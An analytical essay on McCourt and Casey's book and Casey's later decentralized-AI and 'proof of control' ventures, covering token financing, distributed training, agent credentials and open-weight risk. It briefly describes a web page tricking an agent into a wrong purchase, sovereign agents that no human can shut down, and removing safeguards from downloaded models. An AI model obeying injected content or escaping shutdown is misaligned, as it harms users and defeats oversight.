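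The comparison with feeds is useful but incomplete. A feed ranks posts by predicting what a particular user will click on, so it works less well if she withholds her history. A chatbot can write a persuasive essay without knowing anything about her, so withholding her data would do little to limit its influence. The authors' fear of manipulation best fits assistants that remember her conversations and adapt to her, because her data matters more there.

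According to The American Spectator, the final chapter, "Enter AI: It's Decision Time", warns that generative AI could tighten the big companies' hold on data until moving to another kind of internet becomes nearly impossible. McCourt similarly argues in *What it Will Take to Un-Break the Internet* that the five biggest companies will use generative AI to entrench the existing model. If people confide in assistants that those companies own, the companies learn more about them and can build better assistants, which attract more people. But OpenAI's rise without a social network showed that an existing lead in data isn't the only thing that matters.

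In Built In, the authors give readers who want to act one sentence of advice about AI, telling them to look for providers that use "transparent, open-source and decentralized data processing models". These qualities don't always go together. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and someone who runs one on her own laptop can keep her conversations entirely to herself. If she uses a decentralized network instead, she may have to send her questions to a stranger's computer, which ordinarily has to read them to answer. The laptop is better for privacy, although the model on it may be less capable.

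### The NewNet

The authors call the internet they want the "NewNet". Each person would have one login and own her social graph, which would still work when she moved it between apps. Companies could track her only if she opted in, and she could withdraw permission later. She would also set the terms on which a company uses her data, instead of clicking "agree" on the company's terms as she does today.

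If a million users each wrote their own terms, no small company could read them all, so people would probably have to choose from a few standard sets that software can check. A company could also turn away anyone who chose a strict set. Users' bargaining power would depend on whether they had somewhere else to go, which is why portability is the most important feature on the list.

Many independent computers would store the NewNet's information, with no central owner. The combined social graph would become a public resource that any developer could use with permission, so a new app would not have to build a network from nothing. This is a credible way to counter the platforms' main advantage, but only once enough people are in the graph.

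Apps, platforms and AI agents would also use compatible languages. An agent could then arrange a dinner by checking a calendar in one company's app and messaging friends through another's. Part of this has since happened without the NewNet. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI systems to other software, and OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025. The protocol helps agents work across companies, but it doesn't give anyone ownership of their data.

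### How many people have moved

McCourt and Casey tell readers to say goodbye to Facebook, Twitter and Instagram because they "won't be needing them anymore". That depends on other people leaving too, and The American Spectator complains that the book glosses over the difficulty of persuading billions to switch.

MeWe is the main test. In April 2023 it announced that it would bring Frequency to its 20 million users, as Gkritski (2023), in *Social Media App MeWe to Bring Frequency Blockchain's Self-Sovereign Identity*, reported. The number who had moved then grew quickly:

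- about 170,000 in November 2023, according to PR Newswire's *With ~170,000 active users on Web3*
- nearly 700,000 when the book came out, a New York Times figure in McCourt Global's *"OUR BIGGEST FIGHT" in NYT*
- more than a million later in 2024, according to McCourt Global's *Frequency Blockchain Celebrates Over 1 Million Users in Partnership with MeWe*

A million is about 5 percent of MeWe's users, and only a little over half of that million controlled their complete social graph. They were existing MeWe users whom the company was moving across, so the figures don't show that anyone left Facebook to own their data. The latest count is from 2024, so it doesn't show whether growth continued in 2025 and 2026. McCourt sought a much larger audience by bidding for TikTok's American business, but other investors bought it.

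Other networks have had mixed results. In January 2026 the founders of Farcaster, a blockchain-based social network that had raised $150 million in 2024, gave it up. Roberts (2026) concluded in Fortune that if you build such a network, "almost no one will come". Bluesky, which runs on an open protocol without a blockchain, passed 40 million registered accounts in late 2025. Its growth suggests that people will join a network built for portability, but weakens the argument that such a network needs a blockchain.

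### Which ideas were Casey's

The title page credits Frank H. McCourt, Jr. "with Michael J. Casey", and the copyright is McCourt's alone. Kirkus describes McCourt as "assisted by" Casey, and Semafor's notice in McCourt Global's *SEMAFOR Technology Highlights Release of "OUR BIGGEST FIGHT"* uses the phrase "with the help of". Project Liberty calls Casey a co-writer, and his CoinDesk biography calls him a co-author. None of these terms shows who wrote which passages.

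McCourt narrates the book in the first person, mentioning his ancestors' migration and a conversation with the geneticist Todd Golub. But the ideas he presents may not have originated with him. He introduces "digital feudalism" as his own phrase, though Bruce Schneier was comparing technology companies to feudal lords in 2012. Casey's podcast also used the phrase in CoinDesk's *The Labyrinth of Digital Feudalism's Grip and the Quest for Intentionality*, an episode centered on a complaint by his co-host Sheila Warren about Google.

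In the table below, "documented" means the record shows which man, or his team, had the idea first. "Parallel" means Casey made a similar point elsewhere, but no evidence shows that he brought it to the book.

| Idea in the book | Earlier or related source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DSNP as the remedy | Woodham's team, 2021 | Documented as McCourt's side |
| Portable data, like phone numbers | McCourt's family telecom company | Documented as McCourt's |
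| Control of records gives a few companies power | *The Truth Machine*, 2018 | Parallel |
| Self-sovereign identity | *The Truth Machine*, 2018 | Parallel |
| Payment for data and content | Casey's column, May 2023 | Parallel |
| AI will deepen the platforms' harms | Casey's column, April 2023 | Parallel |
| Open-source, decentralized AI | Casey's column, April 2023 | Parallel |
| Consent before use | DSNP, 2021; Casey's column, January 2024 | Parallel |
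| Data as personhood | None established | Unknown |
| The American founding as a model | None established | Unknown |

The resemblance on consent is weak evidence that Casey influenced the book, because the text was probably finished by the time he wrote from Davos. The first chapter describes events of late 2023, and Kirkus posted its review on February 9, 2024. Casey may have taken the idea from the book.

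The advice on AI is more likely to have come from Casey. He had called for open-source development and collective governance of AI almost a year before the book came out. In CoinDesk's *CoinFunds' Jake Brukhman On Decentralizing AI*, he also discussed decentralized computing and AI with an investor while the book was on pre-order. McCourt's 2022 podcast appearance, by contrast, was about protocols and personal data. But ChatGPT came out after that appearance, and McCourt could have become interested in AI by 2023 without Casey's help.

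Blockchain, Casey's favorite technology, is much less prominent than his views on AI. None of the excerpts in Time, Fortune, Built In and Deseret Magazine mentions a blockchain or a token, and neither does the opening of the first chapter. Readers learn that they can "download a self-sovereign wallet" but not that DSNP runs on Frequency. Publishers Weekly still recognized the plan as a version of Web3, the proposed internet in which blockchains let users hold their own data and assets. Omitting these terms probably helped with a general audience sixteen months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, but it leaves the plan without a way to pay the owners of the independent computers that would store the NewNet's information. Casey usually proposes tokens for this.

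## Casey's campaign for decentralized AI, 2024 to 2026

In September 2024, six months after *Our Biggest Fight* came out, Casey became chairman of the Decentralized AI Society, a new nonprofit industry group. At a blockchain conference in Singapore, he said that the big technology companies "own all the data, they own all the compute" and own the regulators as well. Singh's *Decentralized AI Society Launched to Fight Tech Giants Who 'Own the Regulators'* lists eight founding members: CETI AI, Filecoin Foundation, Bloq, Hypercycle, Morpheus, Hemi, Odyssey and Lumerin. Several of them sell things that a decentralized AI network would have to buy, such as file storage on Filecoin's network or capacity in CETI's data centers, so the Society served its members' business interests as well as a cause.

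It aimed to bring in capital for chips and data centers, shape regulation, promote decentralized AI, and develop algorithms for training models across many separate computers. Its early plans also included a venture fund and a regulatory pilot in Bermuda.

Secret Network Foundation (2025), which joined in January 2025, described a collaboration with Bermuda's government on policy for decentralized AI, with a focus on projects like CariGenetics, a company that lets people keep ownership of their health data when they take part in research. In May the Society co-hosted a finance forum with the government, where Casey led a round table. In The Royal Gazette's *Casey*, he called the technology companies' use of our data "the greatest theft that humanity has ever seen". He also praised CariGenetics' founder, the geneticist Carika Weldon, because genomic research has included too few people of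 African descent and some treatments work less well for them as a result. The case for paying people is stronger for this genomic data than for social media data, since researchers need data that few others can supply. Neither the newspaper nor the Society's own announcement that week mentions a regulatory pilot or a venture fund, and there is no evidence that either started.

The Society got a fee-earning machine instead of a fund. The machine is a node on Hypercycle's network, where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf) trade services with each other. According to the Decentralized AI Society (2025), Hypercycle's membership contribution made the Society's node possible. CETI hosts the node, and the Society hopes the fees will build a long-term endowment. The Society therefore earns more if people use this member's product more.

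Casey's biography lists him as an adviser to the same company, Hypercycle, but doesn't say when he began. His bitcoin matters less here because its price doesn't depend on decentralized AI.

### Paying for AI with tokens

Casey's main economic proposal, made in his CoinDesk column of November 1, 2024, was for users to finance decentralized rivals to "The Six", his name for Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. He argued that this was necessary because venture capitalists would never give the rivals enough money to compete. Alphabet had just reported $13 billion in capital spending for a single quarter.

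Under his plan, for example, a family's gaming computer that sits idle most of the day would help train or run an open-source model. The family would also let the model learn from their data, in some form that protects their privacy. The network would pay them in tokens, which they would spend on a personal AI agent that might plan a holiday or sort out their bills.

Families can't pay their electricity bills with tokens unless someone will buy the tokens for dollars. If every family earned exactly what it spent, no outside money would enter the system, so the plan needs customers who use more AI than they supply. Helium, the wireless network with many investors and very little revenue, paid households in much the same way. Paying in tokens helped it recruit suppliers, but it had more trouble finding customers.

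The sums are less absurd than they might seem. Suppose the network pays each device $0.20 an hour, around the clock, for the roughly 2,190 hours in a quarter:

$0.20 × 2,190 = $438 per device

$13 billion ÷ $438 ≈ 30 million devices

Thirty million is a small share of the world's computers, but the pay would be modest. A gaming computer drawing 400 watts uses about seven cents of electricity an hour at typical American prices, which leaves the family thirteen cents an hour for their effort and wear on the machine.

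But thirty million home computers can't substitute for a data center, mainly because they exchange data too slowly. When many machines train one model, each processes different examples, and then they have to combine their updates. For a model with 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one full update is 20 gigabytes. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second needs more than two hours to send it. If training takes 100,000 rounds, the uploads alone take 25 years. Chips in the same data-center server can exchange that much data in a fraction of a second.

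Casey acknowledged the problem of delay and trusted innovators to solve it, and they have made real progress. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of rounds before sharing its updates with the others. If the sites in the example communicate only once every 500 rounds, the uploads take about 18 days, and compressing the updates can shorten this further. But each site normally needs a complete copy of the model plus working memory, which could take 160 gigabytes in this example, while the best home graphics cards have about 32.

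The network also has to deal with cheating, because a family paid by the task could save electricity by returning made-up results. It can catch some of these by giving the same task to several machines, but then it pays more than once for the same work. Keeping the family's data at home and sending only updates doesn't fully protect their privacy. Researchers showed in 2019 that they could sometimes reconstruct a training picture from the update it produced.

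Home devices are better suited to running small models than to training large ones, since a single computer can run a small model without connecting to others. But a family that runs a model this way doesn't need a crypto token.

### How far training over the internet has come

In November 2024 Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that it and its partners had trained on three continents. In March 2026 a team on the Bittensor network presented Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Casey had interviewed Bittensor's founder three years earlier. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, here meaning fragments of words rather than the digital units that Casey wants to pay people with.

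That impressive advance in sixteen months justifies some of Casey's optimism. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of text tokens, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. By the same formula, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 80 times as many. In December 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about a thousandth as much computing as the leading runs, but were growing about twentyfold a year against fivefold. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. They may well not continue, because the decentralized projects started small and have already made many of the easy improvements.

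Participants in both projects used data-center chips, so the work was spread among data centers. This still lets more companies help build a model, but it isn't the economy of household devices that Casey described.

The target has since risen. In February 2026 Alphabet said it expected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, about $45 billion a quarter. On the earlier assumptions, that would pay for about 100 million devices. Casey also called The Six's combined market value of $15 trillion a "war chest". This overstates their advantage because market value reflects the price of their shares and, unlike their capital spending, isn't money they can use.

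### Open weights without shared ownership

The strongest competition to the closed models has come instead from open-weight models, which anyone can download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released one called R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. That October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the leading models on average. The gap was still a matter of months in 2026.

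These models are open, but their ownership is not decentralized. DeepSeek trained R1 on its own computers and alone decided what to train it on and whether to release it. People who download the model can run and modify it, but they have no share in the company and no vote on the next version. In *What Is DeAI?*, the Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade group, describes a complete decentralized AI system as one that distributes control over infrastructure, data, models and applications. Releasing a model's weights distributes control over only the model, and only after the company has finished it.

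Downloadable AI models financed without tokens weaken Casey's claim that token financing is "the only way" to challenge the big companies. A family that wants a private assistant can already run one.

But the family depends on its makers' willingness to keep giving models away. Meta released its Llama models openly for years, then kept the weights of Muse Spark to itself in April 2026. Meta can't take back the Llama models it already released, but nobody outside the company could stop it from changing its policy. A network owned by its users could promise to keep its models open and give users the votes to enforce that promise. This is a better argument for shared ownership than the one about platform incentives, because it applies whether or not a company sells ads.

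### A warning about speculation

Casey warned in the same column that the movement would fail if founders treated decentralized AI as a chance to get rich quickly from tokens. He wanted blockchain projects to collaborate instead of promoting their own coins.

In 2024 three decentralized AI projects, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance and agreed to merge their tokens into one. Fetch.ai's FET became the common token, and holders of Ocean's OCEAN token could exchange it for FET. On October 9, 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation announced that it was withdrawing its directors from the alliance and giving up its membership.

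Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, then publicly accused Ocean of converting about 661 million OCEAN into 286 million FET and sending most of the FET toward exchanges without telling the community. Ocean rejected the accusations and said the tokens had belonged to its community treasury.

Casey's warning was sound, but this dispute is about who could sell hundreds of millions of tokens and when. The founders would have had to settle that even if they had all sincerely wanted to build useful AI, because any large sale lowers the price for everyone else who holds the token. Ordinary companies handle the same problem with securities laws, disclosure rules and shareholder agreements. The alliance had a common token before it had an equally firm agreement about how members could use it.

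### From decentralized AI to proof of control

The Society was still using its original name in May 2025, when CoinDesk's *Tricia Wang* listed Wang as its chief executive. Wang, an ethnographer, had discussed personal data on Casey's podcast in 2020. By February 2026 the Society was called the Advanced AI Society, though an Unchained podcast episode from about that time still used the old name, introducing Casey as chair of "DAIS Global". The Society does not seem to have announced a date or reason for the change.

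Its descriptions of itself suggest a reason. Under the old name it promoted "the adoption of decentralized AI". Constellation Research describes the renamed body as helping businesses adopt "credible alternatives to centralized AI", and a newer version of CoinDesk's *Tricia Wang* defines its mission as promoting "Proof-of-Control". The customer is now usually a company that wants to use AI agents safely. Singularity University's *Tricia Wang* summarizes her sales pitch as the claim that a business can safely deploy autonomous agents only if it can prove it controls them. A bank that distrusts crypto might listen to this pitch but not to a call for decentralization.

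The Society's own definition of proof of control appears in Linux Foundation's *Summit on Human Agency* (2026), the announcement of a conference it co-hosted in Napa, California, on February 23. The term means "cryptographically tamper-resistant technologies that make AI systems independently provable", so that people need not rely on a contract or trust a platform. This definition names a category of products but doesn't specify what they prove. You can prove only statements about a system, such as that it ran a certain program or stayed within a spending limit. The Society has not published a specification that lists these statements, who should be able to check them or how.

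Other groups have described more specifically what such a proof could look like. Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a train ticket for under $100. Under the scheme described in the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, the agent has to present its own identifier, a credential that links the request to her, and a signed statement of what she has authorized it to do. The railway's software checks all three before it accepts the order.

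The railway or a regulator might also want to know what software the agent ran, and a method called attestation can help. A secure chip computes a hash of the program it loads and signs the hash with a built-in key. An outsider then compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that attestation and tamper-resistant logs together could show outsiders that an agent used only permitted data and followed the required policies. Neither requires a blockchain, although one could store the logs.

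Even a perfect set of proofs wouldn't show that the agent did what the woman wanted. If a malicious web page tricks the agent into buying a $90 ticket to the wrong city, every signature is still valid. The proofs do show that she gave the agent permission to spend the money, which helps settle who should pay for the mistake.

### Proofs of human authority

Casey also co-founded H2H, an events company that promotes what his biography calls "proofs of human authority for AI agents", so he has a business interest in this idea too. In the announcement of the Napa conference, which H2H organized, he called for "a human anchor for agent delegation", based on proof that someone is a real person and on verified relationships with people who know them.

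The technique comes largely from the First Person Project. People who know each other exchange signed credentials that confirm their relationship, rather than having their eyes scanned for a global database. LF Decentralized Trust's *ToIP and DIF Announce Three New Working Groups* traces these relationship credentials to a January 2025 paper by the Ayra Association and reports that Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, hopes they can stop impostors from slipping malware into open-source software. According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-20* (2026), the project's plans include zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. For example, a woman could prove that people with valid credentials vouch for her without naming them.

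A thousand fake people can vouch for each other, so counting credentials isn't enough. A checker has to start from some people it already trusts and see whether the woman is connected to them. Someone has to choose those first people, and this method may exclude real people who know nobody in the network.

H2H tested part of the idea in Napa with an app that the identity company Affinidi built. Attendees scanned each other's codes, opened encrypted channels and exchanged relationship credentials. Affinidi's *Human-Authorised Connections in Trusted Communication* reports that the app was downloaded more than 170 times and that 65 percent of those users tried the event's AI agent. The trial shows that conference guests can use the technology to meet each other, but it didn't test whether the credentials keep out a determined impostor or whether an agent with someone's money stays within its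 instructions. The Harvard-based Applied Social Media Lab (2026), which also took part in the conference, said it was still exploring the problem of trust between people and agents.

Like McCourt's project, H2H promises people control over their social graphs. But the focus has largely shifted from who owns AI to who is accountable for an agent. The conference announcement lists four questions: how to tell people from machines, whom an agent represents, what it may do and who is accountable for it. A company could answer all four while renting its agent from OpenAI or Google, which would still control the model even though the company controlled the agent's permissions.

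The new aim is narrower and more achievable, and it is more compatible with safety than some of Casey's earlier ideas. In 2023 he had speculated that an AI that nobody could shut down might be less dangerous. The Linux Foundation page lists delegation that remains "accountable and reversible" among the conference's goals, which would let a person shut off at least an agent's authority.

Some decentralized systems make that switch hard to use. *Sovereign Agents* (2026) describes agents that hold their own cryptographic keys, pay for their own computing and keep running without permission from any single human authority. Such an agent may have no owner who can provide a proof of control. A bank can refuse to deal with it for that reason, but other agents and anonymous markets may deal with it anyway.

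### Whether spreading AI makes it safer

Many people who worry about catastrophic AI risks object to spreading powerful AI at all. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for someone trying to design a biological weapon and close that person's account. Once people can download the model, they can remove its safeguards by training it further, and nobody can recall the copies. Proof of control doesn't help much, because a terrorist has no reason to ask for credentials.

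The number of people with access matters even if nearly all of them are responsible. Suppose each holder of a dangerous model has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With *N* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in 10,000, the risk is about 0.1 percent a year with ten holders and about 63 percent with 10,000. These numbers are invented, and *p* may be far smaller for today's open models, but the formula shows why good intentions on average are not enough when one person can do the damage.

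Concentration can also be catastrophic. A company or government that alone controls a very powerful AI might use it to take over, and no one else would have the means to resist. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists both highly destructive technologies and mechanisms that concentrate power among the challenges of rapid AI progress. Spreading AI also helps defenders, who can use it to repair software or detect an outbreak. This lowers *p*, though not necessarily by enough.

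Spreading AI reduces the risk of a takeover that works only if nobody can fight back, but increases the risk of an attack that one person can carry out alone. Casey's case is therefore strongest for models that can't help much with such an attack, and it weakens as models improve.

Ownership of a model can also be separated from access to it. A million people could own a model together, share its profits and vote on its rules while its weights stayed in a few well-guarded data centers. They could check the power of its managers without each having a copy to misuse. Casey's insistence on open source rules out this arrangement, although the arrangement would give people much of the control he wants for them.
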